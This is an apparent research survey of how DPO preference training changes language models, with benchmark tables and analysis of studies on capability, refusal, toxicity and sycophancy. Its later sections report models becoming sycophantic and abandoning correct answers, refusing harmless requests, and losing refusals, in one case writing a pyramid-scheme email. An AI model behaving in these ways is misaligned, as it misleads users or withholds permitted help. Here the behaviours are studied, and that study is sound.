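The Allen Institute for AI publishes benchmark scores for its open models from before and after DPO. *Tulu 3* (2024) covers models built on Llama 3.1, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) covers the institute's own OLMo 2 family. Ettinger and colleagues do the same for Olmo 3. The DPO stages differed mainly in their data:

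| Models | Preference data | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 271,000 pairs (8B) or 334,000 (70B), from many models and Tülu's own SFT model, rated by GPT-4o; some pairs target constraints | Length-normalised DPO, β = 5, one epoch |
| OLMo 2 | Responses to about 370,000 prompts, from 20 models and OLMo 2's own SFT versions, rated by GPT-4o | DPO |
| Olmo 3 Think | 200,000 pairs, each with a response from a large Qwen3 model and one from a tiny Qwen3 model | DPO, one epoch |
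| Olmo 3 Instruct | 260,000 pairs: the same contrast, plus pairs rated by a GPT model and longer conversations | DPO, one epoch |

The next table gives the scores for general helpfulness and for checkable instructions, before and after DPO.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 12.4 → 33.5 | 72.8 → 81.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 26.3 → 49.6 | 82.1 → 82.6 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 30.4 → 49.8 | 82.4 → 85.0 |
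| OLMo 2 1B | 2.4 → 9.5 | 50.5 → 67.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10.2 → 27.9 | 66.9 → 73.0 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 11.5 → 38.3 | 68.6 → 80.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 16.9 → 44.1 | 72.4 → 83.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 43.9 → 50.6 | 77.9 → 75.9 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 69.1 → 78.6 | 83.9 → 80.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 21.8 → 43.3 | 81.7 → 82.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 42.2 → 69.7 | 87.7 → 87.3 |

General helpfulness rose in all eleven models, by 7 to 28 points. IFEval scores rose in every Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 model, by up to 17 points, but hardly changed in the Instruct models and fell in both Think models. IFBench scores also fell in the Think models, from 30.0 to 28.3 at 7B and from 37.0 to 34.4 at 32B, but rose in both Instruct models.

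The drops in IFEval score are small but probably real. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that a single IFEval score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The 7B scores are averages of three runs, so the 2.0-point drop is nearly three standard errors. The size of the 32B drop is less certain, because another table in the same report shows a drop from 83.7 to 82.3.

The institute's teams chose their preference data and learning rates partly by how well the resulting models scored on these benchmarks. The results therefore reflect careful tuning, and an ordinary DPO run may do worse.

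### What the pairs teach about constraints

Ettinger and colleagues also trained one 7B Instruct checkpoint on several preference datasets. This comparison is more informative about causes because every run starts from the same model.

| Preference data | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 23.8 | 83.2 | 65.5 |
| The OLMo 2 data | 35.2 | 84.5 | 71.3 |
| Newer responses rated by a GPT model | 47.5 | 80.8 | 72.2 |
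| The same, with weak models included and the worst response rejected | 47.0 | 82.3 | 72.6 |
| Large model against small model | 46.1 | 78.6 | 79.1 |
| Large against small, plus GPT-rated pairs | 49.8 | 83.0 | 80.0 |

Trained only on the large-against-small pairs, the model gained 22 points in general helpfulness and nearly 14 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but lost 4.6 on IFEval. Adding the GPT-rated pairs recovered almost all of the loss without reducing the gains. Helpfulness can therefore improve with little loss in instruction following.

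The scores of the two Qwen3 models may explain why their pairs are better for training mathematics than for training a model to follow constraints. In thinking mode, the large model scores 87.4% on IFEval and the small one 62.3%. If their successes were independent, the preferred response would follow the constraints and the rejected one would not in about 33% of pairs on such prompts. The reverse would be true in 8%, and in the remaining 59% both responses would succeed or both would fail. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the two models score 71.0% and 15.2%, so by the same calculation the preferred response would be right and the rejected one wrong in 60% of pairs. But the helpful pairs still outnumber the harmful ones four to one on constraints, so a weak signal can't by itself explain why the constraint-following score fell. Other habits that the model learned from the pairs must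 have outweighed that signal.

Preference pairs built around constraints can supply the missing contrast between responses that follow an instruction and responses that don't. The Tülu 3 team had GPT-4o relax one constraint in a prompt, then used an answer to the relaxed prompt as the rejected response to the original. Adding close to 20,000 such pairs clearly improved the IFEval score and barely lowered the average across all benchmarks. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes training for one epoch, with β = 0.1, on constraint pairs that people wrote and labelled by hand. It reports length control as a particular success.

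Poorly chosen rejected responses can cancel DPO's benefit to instruction following. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), DPO on prompts with constraints did worse than plain SFT on the same prompts. The researchers rejected a response that broke a constraint if they had one, and otherwise rejected the longest response, even though it had met every constraint. Training therefore lowered the probability of some correct responses. Even the rejected responses that broke one constraint may have met the others.

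Reinforcement learning after DPO can raise a model's IFEval score and lower its AlpacaEval 2 score, the reverse of DPO's effect. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 32B Think model after DPO with rewards that included automatic checks of constraints. Its IFEval score rose from 80.6 to 89.0, and to 93.8 after further training, while its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 78.6 to 74.2 and then 69.1. At 7B, models finished reinforcement learning with almost the same IFEval score whether they had gone through DPO (82.3) or not (82.8). The IFEval loss from DPO therefore matters most when DPO is the last stage of training.

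### Mathematics, coding, knowledge and truthfulness

The next table shows the change in score, in points, across the DPO stage. HumanEval+ tests models on writing short programs. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, PopQA tests knowledge of facts about people, places and works, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. A dash means the score isn't in the reports.

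| Model | MATH | HumanEval+ | MMLU | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | +10.5 | −2.8 | +2.8 | 0.0 | +9.3 |
| Tülu 3 70B | +8.6 | +1.1 | +4.4 | −2.3 | +12.2 |
| Tülu 3 405B | −3.5 | +0.6 | +2.2 | −0.3 | – |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.9 | – | +3.5 | −0.4 | +4.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +5.0 | – | −0.3 | −0.1 | +7.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | +5.7 | – | −0.1 | −0.4 | +6.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | +10.9 | – | +1.9 | +1.0 | +12.2 |
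| Olmo 3 7B Think | −2.0 | +3.2 | −0.1 | +3.9 | – |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | +0.3 | +1.6 | −0.1 | +3.9 | – |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | +14.5 | +3.1 | +2.0 | +4.2 | – |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | +12.2 | +4.9 | +2.9 | +4.8 | – |

Gains outnumber losses, and most of the losses are small. The largest gains and losses are both in mathematics. The two Think models already scored about 95% on MATH, which left little room for improvement, but they gained 5.1 and 4.5 points on the harder AIME 2025, where the Instruct models gained 13 and 15. Some of the Instruct models' gain may come from writing longer solutions, because Ettinger and colleagues found that limiting the growth in length lowered scores on MATH and AIME.

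Coding results depend on the test. The 7B Instruct model gained 3.1 points on HumanEval+ but lost 1.2 on LiveCodeBench, a set of harder programming problems. The 32B Instruct model gained 14.2 points on LiveCodeBench. Adding preference data about code doesn't reliably improve coding. Ettinger and colleagues saw coding scores fall when they increased the share of coding prompts, and the Tülu 3 team found that its special preference pairs for coding and mathematics improved neither skill. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), which compares five preference datasets, a specialised coding dataset improved coding but did worse than general datasets on mathematics, reasoning and instruction following.

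Factual knowledge changed little in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. The Olmo 3 models gained about four points on PopQA, but this may not reflect greater knowledge. The score in Olmo 3's evaluation depends on whether the correct answer appears in the response, so a longer response that mentions several candidates could score higher.

TruthfulQA scores rose after DPO in all six models for which scores are available. GPT-4o rated truthfulness and honesty among four qualities in the preference data, so the gain is consistent with the preferences used in training. The test compares the probabilities a model assigns to supplied true and false answers, so the higher scores show that DPO shifted probability towards the true ones. They are weaker evidence about the truthfulness of what the models write. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested DPO and its variants on 13 benchmarks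 and found that truthfulness improved when training began from an instruction-tuned model.

Studies outside the institute also find little general damage. *LSC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, reports no consistent decline from the SFT model, with effects that vary by task and model family. In *RoadMapper* (2026), Qwen3-32B improved from 69.6% to 71.9% on 427 small programming tasks after DPO, a difference of ten tasks that could be due to chance. In a controlled comparison in *CapTrack* (2026), adapting a model to a new domain with DPO caused substantially less loss of existing capabilities than supervised training on instructions did. One explanation is that a preference label only identifies the better response, so the model can satisfy it while keeping most of its old behaviour.

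### Why mathematics is a hard case

Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem often share most of their tokens. Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils and sells 6 pencils:

| | Solution |
|---|---|
| Preferred | 12 × 8 = 96. 96 − 6 = 90. The answer is 90. |
| Rejected | 12 × 8 = 86. 86 − 6 = 80. The answer is 80. |

The preferred and rejected solutions are identical up to the first product, so DPO's upward and downward pushes cancel there. At the product, training raises the probability of 96 and lowers that of 86, as intended. The rest of the rejected solution subtracts correctly from the wrong number and states the result in the usual way, but DPO makes this text less likely too because the label covers the whole response. The hidden states at these positions resemble those in the preferred solution, so training can also lower the probability of steps that a correct solution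 needs.

Small margins add to the problem. *As Simple as Fine-tuning* (2024) notes that two nearly identical solutions can't easily develop a large gap in log-probability. In its example the gap is only 1.2, which gives a margin of 0.12 when β = 0.1. At that margin, the weight on the pair has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.47, so DPO keeps pushing the rejected solution down almost as strongly as it did at the start.

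*Self-Explore* (2024) reports that when the rejected solutions included their conclusions, the trained model often contradicted its own reasoning and gave a final answer unrelated to the steps before it. The researchers then removed the conclusion and the end-of-response token from every rejected solution.

*Full-Step-DPO* (2025) measures the harm most clearly. It compares ordinary DPO with Step-DPO, in which each pair contrasts a correct and an incorrect next step after the same partial solution. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

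| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7% | 70.7% | 79.6% |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B-SFT | 78.5% | 62.3% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeekMath, SFT | 86.4% | 87.3% | 86.6% |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 88.3% | 27.3% | 88.4% |

On this benchmark, ordinary DPO harmed three of the four models and Step-DPO harmed none. This fits the shared-token explanation, because rejecting a single step lowers the probability of less correct text than rejecting a whole solution. But the two methods also train on different text, which could account for some of the difference. Qwen2's score fell so far that it may reflect a failed run, for example one that ruined the format of the answers, more than a gradual loss of arithmetic.

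The choice of preference pairs also affects capability. In *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025), DPO on randomly chosen pairs lowered accuracy on MATH by 0.8 to 1.1 points in three model families, though it slightly raised accuracy on GSM8K. When a verifier selected the pairs, MATH accuracy no longer fell, and GSM8K accuracy rose by 2.3 to 3.8 points over the starting models. The researchers attribute the drop on MATH to noisy labels, which are more common on harder problems.

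Overlap therefore makes harm possible but doesn't make it inevitable. In the mathematics runs by Yan and colleagues, most of the preferred solutions became more likely. Saeidi and colleagues found that DPO and its variants improved mathematical problem-solving, although they did little for complex reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues show that the rejected responses can even be the source of the improvement. They trained a 7B Think checkpoint on the same preferred responses in two ways:

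| | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 71.0 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on the preferred responses | 61.0 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO with the small model's responses rejected | 75.7 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Training the model to imitate the preferred responses made it worse, probably because they were weaker than the examples it had already learned from. Training it to prefer them over much worse responses still improved its mathematics and coding. The two responses in each pair came from models of very different ability, so they probably share less wording than two attempts by one model, which would reduce the overlap problem.

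DPO can help a model solve problems more reliably, solve a wider range of problems, or both. The Olmo 3 Think model solved more AIME problems after DPO even when it had 32 attempts at each, so the gain was not limited to problems it could already solve occasionally. In *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models to write formal reasoning that software can check, DPO mostly improved reliability. The SFT and DPO versions of the 4B model solved the same 7,213 problems at least once, while 25 others were solved only by the DPO version and 8 only by the SFT version. In the 27B model, DPO raised the share of answers with verified reasoning by 4.6 percentage points.

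### Pollanen's sweep of β

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three 7B base models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B) separately at each of 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Pollanen measured capability with short probes that compare the log-probability per token of a right and a wrong answer, so a positive score means the model favours the right one. In LLaMA-2-7B, the DPO margin and the score on the logic probes had a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 values of β. Pollanen concludes that choosing a model by its margin can select one with impaired reasoning.

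Some of the results for Mistral-7B show how the scores moved. The last column divides the reported margin by β.

| β | Logic | Format | Margin | Margin ÷ β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | +4.44 | 1.4 | 2,800 |
| 0.001 | −0.65 | −0.62 | 3.1 | 3,100 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | −1.11 | 7.3 | 910 |
| 0.01 | +0.04 | −0.90 | 5.3 | 530 |
| 0.02 | −0.02 | −1.17 | 5.0 | 250 |
| 0.1 | −0.38 | −1.24 | 8.3 | 83 |

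The logic score was positive at only three values of β, all between 0.008 and 0.012, and near that range its sign could change with the random seed. The format score fell from +4.44 to −1.24 as β rose, and almost all of the drop occurred between the two smallest values of β.

In theory, a larger β holds the model closer to the reference model. Pollanen describes a larger β as stronger "alignment pressure" because β multiplies the preference term in the loss. That description is accurate only for the size of the first gradient step, which increases with β, and Pollanen's optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels that increase.

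The reported margins fit the theory if they include the factor β, as DPO's implicit rewards do. Pollanen doesn't give the formula, but the last column of the table supports this reading. Dividing the margins by β gives a log-probability gap that shrinks from about 2,800 to 83 over the sweep, as it should when the restraint gets stronger. If the margins left out β, the gap would be smallest where the restraint was weakest.

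This changes what the correlation means, because the margin's unit changes with β. A larger margin at a larger β therefore doesn't show that training separated the responses further. If LLaMA-2-7B behaved like Mistral-7B, its logic score was lowest in models that had moved less from their starting point. The format result is also hard to interpret, because Pollanen treats the score at β = 0.0005 as the starting level, but that model probably moved furthest. Training could have produced its high score, and there is no score for the untrained model to compare it with.

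The correlation also does not measure the size of the effect. LLaMA-2-7B's logic score was negative throughout the sweep, and Pollanen describes its profile as flat, so the model did not lose an ability it had shown at another β. The correlation treats 13 neighbouring settings as separate observations, and both quantities may simply depend on β.

In another experiment, on training order, Pollanen compared two Mistral-7B models. The first was trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and the second for 200 steps at β = 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. Over five seeds, the second model had a lower average logic score (−0.12 against +0.29) and a lower format score (−1.02 against −0.76). Pollanen concludes that harm from a high β persists after β is lowered. But the second model also trained for twice as many steps, and no run used 400 steps at β = 0.01, so longer training alone could explain the difference.

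All of these runs were small. The sweep runs used 200 steps and the two-stage runs used 400, all with four pairs per step and low-rank training, which adjusts small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Each skill had two to four probes. At β = 0.01, Mistral-7B's logic score was positive only because one syllogism scored +2.38, while the other two probes scored −0.62 and −1.62. Most recipes use SFT before DPO, but these models had none. The sweep is a reason to test skills directly and repeat runs with several seeds, but it doesn't establish that a large β damages reasoning.

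### Which runs do harm

Harmful runs tend to combine long training with weak restraint, or use pairs that don't isolate the skill they are meant to teach. The Tülu 3 team tested the first of these conditions on an early 8B SFT model, using UltraFeedback and length-normalised DPO with a fixed learning rate:

| β | Epochs | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 55.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
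| 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

With three epochs, the model lost nine points at the smallest β and nothing at the largest, as expected if β restrains training. At β = 5, the model lost 2.3 points when trained for three epochs but gained 1.6 when trained for one. Reducing the learning rate to a fifth also gave the three-epoch run a small gain, to 56.1. Whether a given β is safe or harmful therefore depends on the number of epochs and the learning rate, which also affect how far the model moves. Because the loss is length-normalised, β = 5 corresponds to only 0.02 in the original loss for a 250-token response.

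The best amount of data also depends on the skill. In Ettinger and colleagues' experiments, scores on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and on a set of logic puzzles peaked at about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while scores on the AIME mathematics problems kept improving beyond that. Adding prompts helps more than pairing existing responses in new ways. The Tülu 3 team expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 without adding prompts, and the average score stayed about the same.

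On-policy responses help but aren't essential. Including them raised Tülu 3's average score, but Olmo 3 Think improved in mathematics and coding with pairs written entirely by other models. It matters more that the preferred response is reliably better at the skill in question. This was true of the large-against-small pairs for mathematics but much less so for constraints, and it was less true of the random mathematics pairs than of the verified ones.

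The starting model matters too, but the evidence is less clear. Ordinary DPO left one mathematics model slightly better and another 61 points worse, and the Tülu 3 recipe raised MATH scores at 8B and 70B but lowered them at 405B. These models differ in size, earlier training and sometimes preference data, so the results don't show which property makes a model vulnerable. A model can score well before DPO and still be harmed by it, since the Qwen2 model that collapsed had the highest starting accuracy of the four.

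## Effects on refusals and harmful content

DPO can make a model comply with more harmful requests even when developers use it to teach refusal. Razin and colleagues saw this in two chat models that already refused most unsafe prompts. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

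### Training a model to refuse

The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests for testing refusals, and about 370 of them formed the training set. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model classified each response as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. If both responses were of the same kind, a reward model chose the preferred one, though choosing at random gave similar results. Training lasted one epoch with β = 0.1.

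Because the models were already fairly safe, both responses in the pair were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. In one such pair, Llama declined to write an email recruiting people to a pyramid scheme and ended both refusals by offering other help in the same words, but after DPO it wrote the email.

Razin and colleagues attribute the drop in refusals to likelihood displacement. Two refusals of the same request have different wording but nearly the same meaning, like No and Never in the one-token example, where Yes gained the lost probability. Training on a pair of refusals doesn't teach the model to refuse rather than comply, and it can make both refusals less likely. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell by an average of 59 in Gemma and 48 in Llama, and some of that probability shifted to answers that complied.

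The researchers also trained separately on the two kinds of matched pairs, those with two refusals and those with two non-refusals. Refusal rates fell in both cases, as they had on the full dataset. The result for pairs of refusals is stronger evidence of displacement, because every preferred response in those pairs was a refusal. In pairs of non-refusals, the preferred response complied with the request, so training on them could reduce refusals without displacement.

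The drop might have been smaller with a lower learning rate. Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and kept the largest at which the loss still fell over the epoch. This was 50 times the rate in their one-token experiments.

### Three ways to prevent the drop

The researchers tested three changes. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, which removed the pairs whose responses the model represented most similarly. The second added an SFT term to the loss, which rewards a higher probability for the preferred response. The third replaced the models' own responses with human-labelled refusals and non-refusals from a varied set of other models.

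All three prevented the drop in refusals. The table compares this with the average change in the preferred responses' log-probability.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

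Training on the filtered data still made the preferred refusals much less likely, by a factor of about a trillion in Llama, yet the models refused more often. Low-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one non-refusal, so the lost probability probably went to other refusals. The SFT term made the specific refusals in the data more likely but raised the overall refusal rate less than filtering did. The log-probability of the preferred response therefore poorly predicts whether a model will refuse.

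The comparison varies the amount of training as well as the pairs' content, so it does not isolate the effect of content. Five per cent of the training set is about 18 pairs, less than one batch of 32, while the full dataset filled about 12 batches. Less training could explain why refusals didn't fall, but it doesn't easily explain why they rose. Training on a random 5% of the pairs would be a useful control. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but the refusal rate dropped again when more were kept. The runs on human-labelled pairs used a fifth of the learning rate, which may explain part of their advantage.

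Razin and colleagues do not expect this failure everywhere. They infer that displacement is usually harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has often improved performance and benchmark scores. That inference does not rest on measurements of where the probability went. It is still plausible, because displacement does more harm when few responses are acceptable, as with unsafe requests.

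### Refusing too much

Safety training with DPO can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) applied DPO to a model that had already learned safety policies through SFT. The share of safe responses rose from 86.0% to 94.2% on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and from 96.0% to 97.0% on the safety dataset BeaverTails. But on XSTest, which includes safe questions that sound dangerous, the share of these safe questions that the model did not refuse fell from 91.8% to 80.7%. With preference pairs chosen by standard sampling methods, the share of safe responses reached 100%, but the XSTest figure fell as low as 51.8%.

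The two studies use different models, prompts and pairs, so they don't show exactly what determines whether refusals rise or fall. A likely factor is how the two responses in each pair differ. A model trained on pairs that consistently favour the more cautious answer learns to be cautious in general, even where caution isn't needed, but it doesn't learn this distinction from pairs of near-identical refusals. Developers therefore need to test models on both harmful and harmless prompts, because a higher refusal rate alone could mean either better judgement or indiscriminate caution.

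### Ordinary preference data can erode refusals

Most preference data concern helpfulness, and training on them can weaken refusals that SFT has taught. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, measured this in 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models. All the models had the same SFT, which included examples of refusals, followed by DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They differed only in the last 500 million tokens of text they were trained on before SFT. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rates of two of these models fell during DPO, averaged over three runs.

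| Harmful prompts from | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe part | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The two models refused about equally often after SFT, so a safety test at that point would not have predicted the difference. When a model's earlier training included both safety text and other web text, its refusal rate fell less if the safety text came last.

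Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, also reduced refusal, by 16.9 points in the web-text model and 6.1 points in the safety-text model. Neither the DPO nor the reinforcement learning rewarded compliance with harmful requests. Lu and colleagues describe the decline as a side effect of updates that do nothing to reinforce refusal. With DPO, refusal fell less at a lower learning rate.

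These models are much smaller than those in current use, and the main runs started from a checkpoint trained on only 49 billion tokens, so the size of the drop may be different in current models. Refusals were counted by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" near the start of a response, but a separate classifier gave the same label for 97–99% of responses. A model that refuses less often does not necessarily cause more harm, since a small model that stops refusing may write something useless. The two models had clearly different refusal rates, but a harm classifier found at most a weak difference between their outputs. The safety-text model also refused more harmless prompts than the web-text model, so it kept a tendency to refuse prompts in general.

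### How DPO reduces toxic language

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to reduce toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a base model that continues text and has not learned to refuse. They built 24,576 training pairs from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred text was the model's ordinary continuation, and the rejected text was a continuation steered towards toxic language. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text, an automated toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 after training. The model also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

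Each layer of such a model contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds its own output vector to the hidden state, scaled by how strongly it responds to that state. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose vectors made insults and obscenities more likely. DPO made many small weight changes in earlier layers, which shifted the hidden state so that these neurons responded less, but it hardly changed their vectors. The team concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it. As a check, they altered a few components of the trained model, and its toxicity score returned to about the original level.

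*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a later study with Lee as a co-author, corrected part of this account. The researchers repeated the training on four models. Then, in the original version of each model, they set the 256 neurons most closely associated with toxicity to their average activity after DPO. If these neurons explained the effect, toxicity should have fallen about as much as it did under DPO.

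| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Share of the drop from the 256 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

Most of the reduction came from small shifts spread across the other neurons. Between 52% and 58% of all neurons moved away from toxicity, and the rest moved towards it. When the researchers copied only the shifts away from toxicity into the original models, toxicity scores fell below DPO's in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close to DPO's in Llama and Gemma. A large reduction was likely because they had selected those neurons by the direction of their shift. The result is stronger evidence that the effect is spread across many neurons than it is for the paper's division of them into four groups.

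### What "suppressed but not removed" means

The finding implies that the components that produced toxic text are still in the model, so a low toxicity score after DPO doesn't show that the model has lost the ability. In theory, DPO also only reweights the reference model's responses, so none of them becomes impossible. Later training or other changes to the model may make toxic text common again, so developers have reason to repeat safety tests after every stage. Yang, Sondej and colleagues suggest as a possibility that DPO only thinly masks harmful abilities, and that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring them back.

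Despite this finding, the reduction in toxicity was real. Toxicity fell by half or more in all four models on prompts designed to provoke it. A model without any representation of toxicity would not necessarily be safer, because it could not recognise an insult or moderate a discussion.

Neither study shows that DPO is more superficial than other methods, since neither trained the same models with SFT or RLHF for comparison. Both papers suggest that the weights changed so little because of the KL penalty. But the DPO loss doesn't explicitly measure KL divergence, and a low learning rate or a short run could also keep the changes small. Both studies examined offensive language in base models, not how chat models represent refusals of dangerous requests.

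### Sycophancy before and after DPO

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. Researchers have often blamed preference training for it, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using open models with published checkpoints from each training stage. Two of the models, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, were trained with DPO. The scores are the percentages of responses that were sycophantic after SFT and after DPO.

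| Test | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinions | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validates the user when giving personal advice | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Sycophancy rose after DPO in four of the six comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and fell in the other two. Most of the sycophancy was already present after SFT. On the personal-advice test, SFT had added 31 points in OLMo 3 and 27 in Tülu 3, far more than DPO added in any comparison.

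Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in the same OLMo 3 model. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then had the user object in one of 11 ways. The share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. In Tülu 3, this share fell slightly.

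For each model, the two studies found an effect in the same direction when the user disputed a correct answer. The effect's size for OLMo 3 may have differed because of the tests. Yang, Zehr and colleagues used open-ended mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful objections, and OLMo 3 already gave in about 60% of the time before DPO.

Blank and colleagues traced the rise to the models that wrote the preference data. In nearly half of OLMo 3's pairs, the preferred response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. On the sycophancy test, the large model was sycophantic 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed to prefer the small model's responses. Both runs used the same prompts and responses, so the difference must have been caused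 by which model's responses were preferred.

DPO's theory helps explain this. Suppose one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one, with probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. The labels then reveal only which model wrote which response, and the reward that best explains them is log(p⁺/p⁻). Substituting it into DPO's ideal solution gives a model proportional to

π₀(y | x) × (p⁺(y | x)/p⁻(y | x))^(1/β)

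Training therefore favours whatever the first model writes more often than the second, whether or not the developers wanted it. Across 15 DPO runs with different pairs of models, the log of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. SFT on the preferred responses alone raised the sycophancy rate less than half as much as DPO did. Six other preference losses raised it at least as much as DPO.

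The formula doesn't explain how the behaviour spreads to kinds of conversation that hardly appear in the data. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 examples. None of those 11 showed the model giving up a correct answer. The researchers could not find a small set of examples that caused the behaviour, and removing up to 60,000 suspect pairs had little effect.

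The source of the preference pairs was easier to change. Training on only the half of the data in which a GPT model had rated responses from many models produced less than half the increase. Tülu 3's official data also came from many models. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from the two Qwen3 models, Tülu 3's sycophancy more than doubled from its level after SFT.

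## Changes to the data and the loss that reduce side effects

Researchers have tried to reduce DPO's side effects by changing the loss, the optimiser or the preference pairs. Most compare their method with a plain DPO run that they tuned less or not at all. The few researchers who tune every method equally find much smaller gains.

### Keeping the preferred response from losing probability

Let r⁺ and r⁻ be the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. The DPO loss is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), so it can fall while r⁺ is negative, provided r⁻ is more negative. Three variants change the quantity inside σ. The table applies them to the worked example from the discussion of margins, where β = 0.1. There, the preferred response lost 5 units of log-probability and the rejected response lost 15, so r⁺ = −0.5 and r⁻ = −1.5. In the table, q is the rejected response's probability divided by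 its reference probability. Every loss starts at 0.69.

| Loss | Quantity inside σ | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | r⁺ − r⁻ | 0.31 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.8 | r⁺ − f × r⁻ | 0.40 |
| BDPO, w = 0.5 | r⁺ − β log(wq + 1 − w) | 0.93 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | r⁺ − r⁻ − λ × max(0, −r⁺) | 1.70 |

Under DPO and DPO-Shift, this change counts as an improvement. Under BDPO and DPO-Positive, it makes the loss worse.

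*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) recounts that DPO can lower accuracy on pairs whose responses differ by only a few edits. Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive for such pairs. It adds a penalty that is zero as long as the preferred response is at least as likely as under the reference model. Below that point, the quantity inside σ becomes (1 + λ)r⁺ − r⁻, which makes the upward push on the preferred response 1 + λ times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one. In a small step on one pair, the preferred response's probability then falls only if the inner product g⁺·g⁻ exceeds (1 + λ)‖g⁺‖², instead of ‖g⁺‖². A fall is therefore less likely but still possible, and the loss still decreases during one if the rejected response loses more than 1 + λ times as much log-probability.

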